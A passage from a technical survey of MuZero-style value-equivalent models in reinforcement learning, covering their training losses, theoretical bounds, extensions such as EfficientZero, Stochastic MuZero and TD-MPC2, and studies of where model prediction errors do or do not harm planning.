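Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.6 instead of 1 after applying $g$ twice. Training adjusts $f$, $g$ and $h$ together, because all three contributed to the error. In this way $h$ learns to record whatever helps predict later values, and $g$ learns to carry that information forward.

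### Results in games

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero with a smaller network, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The previous best method, a model-free system called R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. A version that re-ran its search on stored past play to get new training targets reached a median of 731% with a hundredth of the data. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

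Search helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as search time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, and its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect one. In Atari, the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. By the end of training, the prior had learned much of what earlier searches had found.

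Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning and no search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. They suggest that search provides better training targets than Q-learning does. But the experiment changed the targets and removed search at the same time, so it can't show how much of MuZero's advantage comes from having a model.

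### What the losses leave free

MuZero's loss doesn't compare latent states with images, so a latent state doesn't need enough information to reconstruct the image. If no reward, value or search result depends on the vase, the latent state can omit it.

The loss also never compares an unrolled latent state with the encoding of the observation that followed. After two steps along the short route, the robot has one code from applying $g$ twice and could get another by applying $h$ to its new camera image. Training pushes both codes to give the same value, policy and later rewards, but the codes can be completely different. In principle, $g$ could just store the original code with a list of the actions taken since, and $f$ would have to compute their consequences.

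Training on real rewards rules out some strange models. The motionless model, in which actions change nothing, needs invented rewards, and MuZero's reward loss would penalise those in any task with intermediate rewards.

### The link to proper value equivalence

*Proper Value Equivalence* relates a simplified version of MuZero's loss to the requirement that a model give a policy its true value function. The simplified loss drops the policy term, uses squared errors, and treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's:

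$$\ell=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[(z_{t+k}-v^k)^2+(u_{t+k}-r^k)^2\Big].$$

Let $\pi$ be the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. A model is properly value equivalent for $\pi$ exactly when $K$ applications of its Bellman operator leave the true value function $v_\pi$ unchanged. If we average over the states that $\pi$ visits in the long run, the simplified loss limits how far this condition can fail:

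$$\big\|v_\pi-\tilde T_\pi^K v_\pi\big\|^2\le ab\;\mathbb E[\ell],\qquad a=\gamma^K\,\frac{\kappa+\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n},\qquad b=a+K+2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of real rewards in the value target. The proof assumes that the value estimate's largest error at any state is at most $\kappa$ times its typical error on the states that $\pi$ visits. This excludes estimates that are accurate on those states but very inaccurate elsewhere.

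The bound is very loose. With MuZero's Atari settings ($K=5$, $n=10$, $\gamma=0.997$) and $\kappa=1$, its lowest possible value, the factor $ab$ is about 4,760. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the squared error is below about 48. In a random environment, the loss can't reach zero even for a perfect model, because real returns vary around their average. The result is therefore more useful for explaining what minimizing the loss is meant to achieve than as a guarantee about a trained network.

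The bound also covers only one policy, but to guarantee optimal planning, a model must give the right values for every deterministic policy. Grimm and co-authors therefore stored 128 past versions of MuZero's policy and value outputs, and trained the model to predict the values of those policies too. Because the rewards came from the current policy, the researchers used V-trace, a standard correction, to estimate what the older policies would have earned.

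They tested this on the 57 Atari games with 500 million frames per game and three training runs each. The median score rose. The modified version did better on 32 games, worse on 21 and tied on four, a difference that was just statistically significant ($p=0.044$). The effect varied widely between games. Road Runner went from about 152,000 to 572,000 points, while Wizard of Wor fell from about 79,000 to 54,000. The extra values also give the network more to learn from, which could explain part of the gain whether or not the model's plans became more reliable.

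### Putting the next code back

MuZero trains its model to predict only rewards, values and policies, which becomes a problem when data is scarce. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that a reward is a single number, often zero, and that the value and policy targets are noisy, so together they give $g$ too little to learn from. Their system, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss that pulls the unrolled latent state towards the encoding of the observation that followed. That encoding has at least several hundred dimensions, so each transition provides far more training signal.

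EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. In the video game Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. A third change uses the model to update old value targets.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. The scores below use the same human-based scale as before.

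| System | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 88% | 34% |

Removing either of the other two changes did less damage. To see what the consistency loss had done, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and used a decoder to turn latent states back into images. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen whether or not the network had trained with the loss, but it could reconstruct predicted future screens only if the network had. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the latent states that $g$ and $h$ produce, so the predicted states may still have contained the information in a form the decoder couldn't use.

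*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses a similar loss for robots and other systems with continuous actions. It trains the model to predict its next code, the reward and the value, again without reconstructing observations. To plan, the program samples many short action sequences and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the predicted value at the end. It then samples new sequences closer to the best ones, and after a few rounds it carries out the first action. A learned policy supplies some of the candidate sequences, much as MuZero's prior guides its tree search.

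Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters (the settings that researchers usually tune for each task), and it did better overall than the earlier methods they compared it with. They also trained one agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. Adding tasks normally reduces the number of models that work for all of them, but every part of this agent's model, including the dynamics, also receives a code for the current task. The agent could therefore learn somewhat different dynamics for different tasks.

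A consistency loss is a stricter requirement than proper value equivalence. In a deterministic world, a model that always predicts the right reward and next code meets the two conditions for bisimulation. Such a model can still omit the vase, because if the encoder leaves the vase out of every code, the model can predict the next code perfectly without it.

### Putting chance back

The original MuZero predicts a single next latent state for each action, which can mislead its search when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot can either take a certain reward of 0.7 or visit a house whose door is equally likely to have a bell or a knocker, where it earns 1 for using the right one. It will see the door before it acts, so the visit is worth 1, ignoring discounting. But a deterministic model has only one latent state for both doors. If the robot rang or knocked at random in the training data,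 the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for either ringing or knocking, so the robot takes the 0.7 if its search looks this far ahead.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which separates the effect of an action from the chance event that follows. The model first predicts an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. It then predicts the probabilities of several chance outcomes, and the search branches on them so that it can plan a different action for each. In the door example, it would plan to ring at one door and knock at the other. During training, an encoder assigns each real outcome a code based on the observations that follow, and the model learns to predict that code. The model therefore has to predict something about what it will see, but much less than an image.

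This version matched MuZero in Go and clearly beat it in 2048, a puzzle game with random tiles. In backgammon it outperformed a strong program, GNUbg Grandmaster, with a much smaller search. The model learned 21 chance outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go.

### Training values with a random model

Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if minimising it cannot select a wrong answer when a right one is available. Without a variance correction, common value-aware losses are not calibrated for models with random outcomes, because minimising them favours models with too little randomness.

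MuZero also uses the same loss to train its value function, and this fails even if the model is perfect. Suppose a landing leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0. The loss compares the value of a room sampled from the model with the return from the room the robot actually entered. These rooms differ half the time, so the average target for either room is 5, and training pulls both rooms' values towards 5. The landing's value would still be right, but a planner could no longer tell which room was better.

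Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this, because it only guarantees that the average over the rooms is right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss to train only the model. A separate, standard loss can train the value function by comparing each state's value with the reward and next value that followed it.

In tests on 1,000 small random MDPs, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The MuZero-style loss did poorly even in deterministic environments, because the models started training with highly random predictions.

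Deterministic models avoid the variance problem, but a consistency loss can cause another. If the loss uses squared distance, the best single prediction is the average of the possible next codes. Suppose the two rooms have the codes 1 and −1. The model then predicts 0, which is right only if the value function gives the code 0 a value of 5. This is guaranteed if the value function is linear plus a constant, but neural networks need not learn such a function.

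In practice, the choice between stochastic and deterministic models is less clear. On simulated dog tasks, Voelcker and colleagues found that stochastic models did better than deterministic ones, even though the simulator was deterministic. They suggest that randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. On humanoid tasks, a deterministic model did best.

### The family in 2026

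MuZero is now a textbook method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents value-equivalent models as a separate type that learns to be useful for planning rather than visually faithful. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses MuZero as its example of a planning-oriented latent model.

Researchers are still extending the family, especially for continuous control with little data. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) builds on the TD-MPC line, which, like MuZero, trains the reward and value networks on unrolled latent states. TD-MPC methods also train the dynamics to predict the next code, which constrains the latent states more than MuZero does in order to speed up learning.

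Theory for MuZero-style learning is starting to emerge in simpler settings. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for provable versions of it in systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Like MuZero, the methods it studies learn the dynamics only implicitly, by predicting costs and related quantities at later steps.

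## How far can a MuZero-style model be trusted on actions the agent rarely takes?

MuZero trains its model only on actions it took, so nothing directly corrects the model's predictions for other actions. The theoretical guarantee that *Proper Value Equivalence* derives from MuZero's loss is similarly limited to the behaviour policy.

Training corrects predictions about rare actions, but only weakly. Suppose the delivery robot takes a side passage on 1% of its visits to the fork, and the model's reward prediction for the passage is wrong by 0.5. This adds $0.01\times0.5^2=0.0025$ to the average squared error, the same as being wrong by 0.05 on every visit. Unusual sequences are even rarer. If four actions each have a 10% chance, the robot takes all four in a row once in 10,000 attempts on average. A neural network may still generalise well from familiar actions to unfamiliar ones, so researchers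 have to measure its accuracy on rare actions.

### Comparing the model with the true simulator

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's networks at several points in training. For a given state and sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real rewards $r$ with the model's predicted rewards $\hat r$:

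$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|.$$

The test for a whole policy averages each of the two sums over the sequences that the policy would produce, then takes the difference. It does not use MuZero's value network, so it tests only the learned dynamics and rewards.

For the agent's own behaviour policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon. The longest horizons were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths MuZero used to unroll its model in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

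He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and all sequences of four in the other two games. In all three games and throughout training, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The pattern seemed to become clearer later in training, possibly because the agents' choices had become less random.

No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so errors on them may not matter much. Errors about better policies matter more, because planning is supposed to find such policies. He et al. therefore used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five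 steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. With a 50-step horizon, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer in all three games.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similar problem with the value networks of TD-MPC2, the planning program for continuous control. It tested how well they predicted the value of a stronger agent's policy on a task where a simulated dog has to run. The network trained without TD-MPC2's planner greatly underestimated the policy's value and predicted almost the same value for every episode. The network trained with the planner made much smaller errors, probably because the planner had tried a wider range of actions.

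### The policy prior as a restraint

Next, He and colleagues tested MuZero's search without its policy prior, giving every action the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the results would depend more on the model.

| Environment | Search without the policy prior | Search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but much worse than with the true simulator | Better than the prior alone |
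| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

Even where search improved on the prior, the improvement was much smaller with the learned model than with the true simulator. But the test was severe, because the searches went up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead in the three games, much further than the model had to predict in training. Some of the failures may therefore come from the long horizon rather than unfamiliar actions. With its value network in place, MuZero played substantially better than its prior alone in all three games.

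He et al. argue that the prior keeps the search on actions for which the model is accurate. If the prior only saved time, a search without it should catch up after enough simulations. It did catch up with the true simulator, but the gap closed much more slowly with the learned model. They also tested the explanation directly on Cart Pole agents early in training. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model made smaller errors on the sequences the search explored.

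The prior can keep MuZero's search from trying a rarely taken action for thousands of simulations. Suppose the robot's usual route is worth 0.81, and its prior gives 0.99 to that route and 0.01 to the side passage. The passage is a dead end, but the model predicts that it leads straight to the door, which would be worth 1. If the values need no rescaling, the search first tries the passage after about 3,500 simulations, so the model's error doesn't affect a search of 50 or 800. But in a search of 10,000, about 6,500 simulations go down the passage, and the robot will probably take it. With equal priors, the search tries the passage by the fourth simulation and chooses it in most simulations after that.

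*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this effect more generally. Let $p$ be the prior and $Q_a$ the search's value for each action. The shares of visits that the actions receive are close to the probabilities $y$ that maximise

$$\sum_a y_aQ_a-\lambda_N D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,y).$$

The last term penalises departures from the prior, and its weight $\lambda_N$ falls as the number of simulations $N$ grows. A longer search therefore relies more on the model's predictions and less on the prior.

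This may help explain why very long searches can make MuZero play worse. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that performance on the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, while performance in Go and Gomoku (five in a row) kept improving. They attribute the decline to prediction errors that accumulate as the model looks further ahead. Their models for the board games were also more accurate than those for the Atari games.

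### Strong play with an inaccurate model

An agent can play well with such a model if it doesn't rely on the model much when it acts. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They limited where MuZero could use deep search and scored each version on a scale from an untrained policy (0%) to the full program (100%).

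| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when the agent could take the actions that search selected and learn from the results. Search at test time was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, but added little in most other tasks. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator at test time raised the median score by only about 2 percentage points. This may be because the policy prior was already nearly optimal in many tasks, leaving little for search to improve.

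Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action without consulting the prior. Performance collapsed even when the search used the true simulator instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and choosing the one with the highest value did much worse than following the prior. They suggest that the value network makes large errors on positions the agent would rarely reach. The prior therefore protects the search from errors in the values as well as in the dynamics.

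Errors can also partly cancel. When Guei and colleagues averaged value predictions along a sequence of moves in Go, the average was much more accurate than a single prediction, probably because some predictions were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors there mostly had the same sign. Averaging can't help much if the search favors actions whose values the model overestimates.

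MuZero's internal codes show further signs of trouble, though these signs are harder to interpret. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) studied MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They encoded each real observation from a successful run, then encoded only the first and let the model predict the later codes. The two sequences of codes passed through different regions of the latent space, which MuZero's loss allows. The predicted values can still be accurate, but what the network learns about codes in one region may not apply to codes in the other.

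Guei and colleagues trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into boards and screens. The reconstructions were less accurate when the model predicted further ahead, and for positions from early training, which the final agent rarely met. In Gomoku, illegal moves and moves after the end of the game produced blurred boards. Yet the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, so the search could still use them.

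### Do newer models have the same problem?

He et al. tested plain MuZero, without a consistency loss, and warn that their results may not apply to models trained with additional losses. Their environments were also small and deterministic, so the results provide little evidence about stochastic ones, where Voelcker et al. found that MuZero's loss can favour the wrong model.

A consistency loss doesn't remove the dependence on the data. TD-MPC2 has such a loss, but its planner collects the data while its value network estimates the returns of a separate learned policy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found that the value network overestimated this policy's value by 15% on a simple hopping robot, 231% on a trotting dog and 2,159% on a running humanoid with hands. If the network overestimates the value of a state that the learned policy would visit but the planner avoids, the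 agent never collects the experience that would correct the error. When Lin and colleagues modified TD-MPC2 to keep the learned policy close to the actions in the data, it performed much better, especially on humanoid tasks.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that TD-MPC2 could also earn high rewards with inaccurate dynamics. They compared the model's predicted codes with the encodings of what really happened, using $R^2$, which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always predicting the average. Ten steps ahead in a cart-pole task, TD-MPC2 scored 97% when it received the true physical state but only 30% when it learned from images. They then removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the dynamics alone. Agents trained on images did much worse on the cart-pole and pendulum tasks, while agents trained on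 the true state did about as well as before.

One of their results seems to conflict with those of He and colleagues. With one exception, the models were no more accurate on data from their own controllers than on data from random actions. But $R^2$ measures error relative to how much the codes vary. A trained controller may keep the system within a narrow range, which would lower $R^2$ even if the error were no larger. $R^2$ also covers the whole code, whereas He and colleagues measured only errors in predicted reward.

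### Planners that exploit errors

Planning can amplify the effect of a model's errors because the planner selects the plan with the best predicted result, which may be a good plan or one that the model overrates. If a planner compares 300 equally good plans and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the selected plan's predicted result will exceed its true result by about 2.9 standard deviations of the error on average.

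In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in three recent latent models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. These models learn to predict future codes, not rewards or values. To reach a goal, a planner looks for actions whose predicted final code is close to the code of a goal image. One common planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new sequences similar to those and repeats the process 30 times.

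Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round on Wall, a task in which an agent must get through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's predictions kept improving. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8% of such problems.

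The model's predicted distance to the goal was about as small for plans that failed as for plans that succeeded, so it could hardly be used to predict failure. Restricting each action to the range in the training data helped on Wall, but not on a cube-moving task, where nearly all the actions were already within that range. In the cube task, the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

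Much of the failure on Wall occurred because the training data recorded only half the distance the agent moved, and the planner exploited the resulting error. Retraining on corrected data raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. Tian and colleagues also found a remedy that left the model unchanged. A small network estimates the total action between predicted codes, and the planner penalises plans that don't match the estimate. This raised success to 76%. Like MuZero's prior, the penalty discourages plans that exploit the model's errors, but it depends on whether the actions fit the predictions rather than on whether they are familiar. It did not significantly help the six planners that already lost few problems.

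Frequent replanning can also limit the damage. The agent on Wall succeeded 88% of the time, even without the penalty, when each search stopped after ten rounds and the agent could make a second plan after seeing where the first had taken it. This works only if the agent can recover from a bad first plan.

### Predictions about untried behaviour

Given these results, a MuZero-style model's predictions are weak evidence about what would happen if the agent behaved in a new way. If someone uses the robot's model to check whether an unfamiliar route is safe, the robot's good record on its usual routes is little reason to trust the prediction. There is even less reason to trust it if a planner proposed the route because the model rated it highly.

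The model may also give no sign that its predictions are unreliable. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes agents that learned from fixed data and then entered unfamiliar states. Their models sometimes assigned these states the wrong codes, which led the agents to choose poor actions. In some cases, a network meant to detect unfamiliar inputs failed to flag these codes.

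The most direct remedy is to collect data on the new behaviour. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this by running the planner's proposed actions, recording what really happens and retraining the model on the results. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, instead include the model's uncertainty in the search, so the agent can seek out situations it knows little about. Their agent solved exploration problems that ordinary MuZero-style agents almost never solve. Both methods require trying the uncertain actions, in a simulator or the real world, so they are least useful for actions too dangerous to test.

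## Which prediction errors spoil decisions, and which are harmless?

The standard result linking a model's accuracy to the quality of its decisions is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). It turns a limit on the model's error at each step into a limit on its error about long-run value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's expected rewards are off by at most $\varepsilon_R$. Suppose also that for every state and action, the differences between the model's transition probabilities and the true ones add up to at most $\varepsilon_T$. Then for every policy,

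$$|v_\pi(s)-\tilde v_\pi(s)|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The transition term has a square in the denominator because one wrong transition can make every later reward wrong too.

This limit is often too loose to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. If the model gets the rewards right but puts 5% of the probability in the wrong place at each step, then $\varepsilon_T=0.1$ and the lemma allows an error of 495. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the usual proof, which counts a fresh 5% as misplaced at every step. After 20 steps it has counted all the probability, and it keeps counting. In fact the model and the world must still agree on at least $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the probability. Keeping track of this overlap gives a better limit,

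$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

which comes to 83 in this case.

Nobody can improve on that without further assumptions, because some models are this bad. Suppose a robot sits in a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 100. If its model wrongly includes a 5% chance per step of falling into a cellar with no reward and no exit, the room's value under the model is only 16.8.

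An agent that follows its model's best plan can lose up to twice the limit on the value error, so even the better formula guarantees nothing here. It guarantees a loss of at most 10 out of 100 only if the model misplaces no more than about 0.05% of the probability at each step.

Both formulas give the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do most harm. In the three-room house, the wrong model predicted that the robot would end up in the study instead of the kitchen 40% of the time, so $\varepsilon_T$ was 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, Lobel and Parr's limit on the error in value is 7.8 out of a possible 10. The real error was zero, because the two rooms were worth the same. The 2022 survey also gives a version of the lemma that averages the model's error over its training data and adds a term for how far a policy departs from the behaviour policy. This version is consistent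 with the finding that MuZero's model is worst on actions the agent rarely takes, but it still doesn't account for whether an error matters.

An agent can also avoid accumulating simulation errors by predicting the final result directly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the guarantees for an agent that chooses among candidate actions whose results score between 0 and 1. If the agent simulates 20 steps with a 2% error at each and then scores the last state to within 0.05, its estimate can be off by as much as 0.45. A direct predictor's guarantee doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it is better here if the predictor's error is below 0.45. The bounds don't show which predictor is easier to learn.

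### Tolerating small errors

Value equivalence does take account of where errors fall, but a learned model will hardly ever satisfy it exactly. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, therefore allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model qualifies at order $k$ if $k$ Bellman updates bring it within $\varepsilon$ of the true result at every state:

$$\big\|T_\pi^k v-\tilde T_\pi^k v\big\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

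How well the agent then plans also depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$. Let $\beta$ be the largest distance from any policy's true value function to the nearest weighted average of functions in $\mathcal V$. If the model meets the condition for all policies, Grimm and colleagues' results imply that its best plan loses at most

$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon+2\gamma^k\beta)}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, $k=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the loss is at most 1 if $\mathcal V$ covers every value function. If some value function is 0.1 away from the nearest member of $\mathcal V$, the bound rises to 4.6. Raising $k$ to 5 lowers that bound to 0.8, but it is harder to stay within 0.05 after five updates than after one.

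The same formula applies when an agent has only estimates of the value functions, with the error of those estimates in place of $\beta$. Rough estimates therefore still give a guarantee, which partly answers the objection that a designer needs to know the value functions before fitting the model.

A designer with a small model has to trade $\beta$ against $\varepsilon$. Adding functions to $\mathcal V$ reduces $\beta$ but tends to increase $\varepsilon$, because the model has more to get right. Grimm and colleagues tested this on the Four Rooms grid. They limited the rank of each model's transition tables, meaning how many independent patterns of next-state probabilities a table could combine, and fitted the models to between 1 and 19 random functions. Among the models with the least capacity, some fitted to fewer functions planned better than those fitted to more. This happened only in one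 region of their results, in one small environment, but it shows that fitting a weak model to more functions can make its plans worse.

### Trading bits for regret

In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) measure a model's size in information. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds and learns over many episodes. In each episode, it draws one world from its current beliefs, simplifies it, plans in the simplified version, and updates its beliefs from what happens.

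The simplification uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers lossy compression. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two models' Bellman updates, over the chosen policies and functions. The rate $\mathcal R(D)$ is the least information about the true world that a simplified model can keep with an expected distortion of at most $D$. Zero distortion means exact value equivalence. The rate falls as $D$ rises or as the designer removes policies and functions from the requirement.

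Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\Gamma K\,\mathcal R(D)}+2KH\sqrt D.$$

The square-root term accounts for the regret from learning the simplified model, and the other term accounts for the regret from its inaccuracy. $\Gamma$ limits how much regret the agent incurs for the information it gains. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that such a limit exists and leave the proof to later work.

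Suppose $H=10$, $\Gamma=100$, and exact value equivalence requires 1,000 units of information, while a model with a distortion of 0.0001 requires 100. With the simplified model, the agent may lose up to 0.2 per episode indefinitely, but it learns that model much sooner. The bound is lower for the simplified model over roughly the first 1.2 million episodes and lower for the exact one after that.

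Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the trade-off with a world made of many independent parts, where the $n$th part can add at most $1/n$ to the reward at each step. If there are 1,000 parts, ignoring the last 500 gives up at most about 9% of the highest possible reward. An agent that tries to learn the full model would spend as much effort on the last part as on the first. A designer can also start from a fixed capacity, such as the number of bits the agent can hold, and find the smallest distortion achievable within it.

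The easiest models to learn preserve only the optimal action values. In worlds with finitely many states, Arumugam and Van Roy's bound for exact models of this kind grows with the square root of the number of states rather than the number itself. But such a model can be as misleading about other policies as the motionless model, in which actions change nothing.

### The same total error, different plans

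These bounds don't show how much the location of errors matters in practice. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured this in a small world where they knew which variables were relevant. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six variables are relevant: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six affect neither the reward nor the relevant variables: a colour that stays fixed during an episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two wandering objects.

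The researchers made 48 models by adding random noise to the true transitions, with separate amounts for the relevant and irrelevant variables. They also trained seven neural network models. The same planner searched ahead with each model and scored the predicted states using the exact optimal value function.

Noise on the irrelevant variables did nothing, even when it raised the total error from 0.02 to 1.86. Noise on the relevant variables was harmless while it was small, because the planner rounds positions to whole grid cells, and then rapidly became ruinous:

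| Noise per step on relevant variables (positions in grid cells) | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 93% |
| 0.20 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 37% |

Two of the models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the one with noise only on irrelevant variables succeeded 97% of the time and the other 37%. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. Decision-relevant prediction error, which counts errors only on the six relevant variables, had a correlation of −0.84. Whether Wang and colleagues weighted those variables equally or by their effect on value made no difference.

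Part of this result follows from the design. The planner never uses the irrelevant variables, so errors in them cannot affect its choices. The correlation with total error would also have been stronger if fewer of the 48 models had heavy noise in those variables. The experiment is more useful for showing how large the effect can be at a fixed total error, and how sharply performance falls once errors exceed the precision that decisions require.

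Relevance also depends on the task. In another version, the colour determines which of two squares is the goal, and the other square is a trap. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour and one with the same amount of noise on the flipping bit. On the original task, agents using either model succeeded 97% of the time. On the new task, the success rate with the noisy colour fell to 82%, mostly because agents walked into the trap, while the rate with the noisy bit stayed at 97%. The model with the noisy colour had the lower total error (0.310 against 0.333), so choosing the more accurate model would have led to worse decisions on the new task.

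### Rare events and unknown relevance

A model can also be accurate on the relevant variables almost all the time and be useless. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", where 1 means yes. The planner treated the door as openable only at 0.5 or above, so the door stayed shut in every simulated future. The agent wandered around the first room and never succeeded.

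The average error barely reflects this failure. If pickups make up one transition in 200, a squared error of 0.67 on each adds only about 0.003 to the average. A network trained on a mixture of random and expert moves had a slightly higher average error on the same variable, 0.080 against 0.070, yet succeeded 75% of the time. Giving extra weight to pickups and door openings in training cut the error on those events to a third. Success rose to 79%, but that gain is within the noise.

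Decision-relevant error didn't reliably predict how well the seven trained networks performed, and networks with more error by either measure tended to do slightly better. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error, whose training ignored the irrelevant variables, succeeded only 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that its simulations drifted away from the situations in its training data. The network still took all twelve variables as input, so its untrained predictions about colours and wandering objects probably corrupted its later ones. Leaving those variables out of the inputs as well might have avoided the problem.

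The researchers knew which variables were relevant only because they had built the world. When they tried to estimate relevance from exploratory data, by learning a value function and checking how much it changed with each variable, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant variables. The resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Wrongly guessing that the fixed colour was relevant weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Omitting half of the relevant variables did no harm, but only because those models had equal noise on all six.

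### Errors that change the choice

Planners that work from camera images have no list of variables to sort into relevant and irrelevant, so *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors change the planner's choice. As in Tian and colleagues' experiments, the planner picks the action sequence whose predicted code is closest to a goal image's code. An error that changes every candidate's predicted distance equally therefore doesn't change the choice.

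Suppose three candidate plans really end at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from the goal. A model that predicts 5, 6 and 7 has a mean squared error of 9, but the planner still picks the best plan. A model that predicts 2.6, 2.4 and 4 has a mean squared error of only 0.24, but the planner picks the second-best.

Let $c_k$ be the true distance for candidate $k$ and $\hat c_k$ the predicted one. Lu and colleagues define the decision-relevant residual as the error that remains after the most favourable rescaling and shift:

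$$\min_{a>0,\;b}\;\max_k\,|a\hat c_k+b-c_k|.$$

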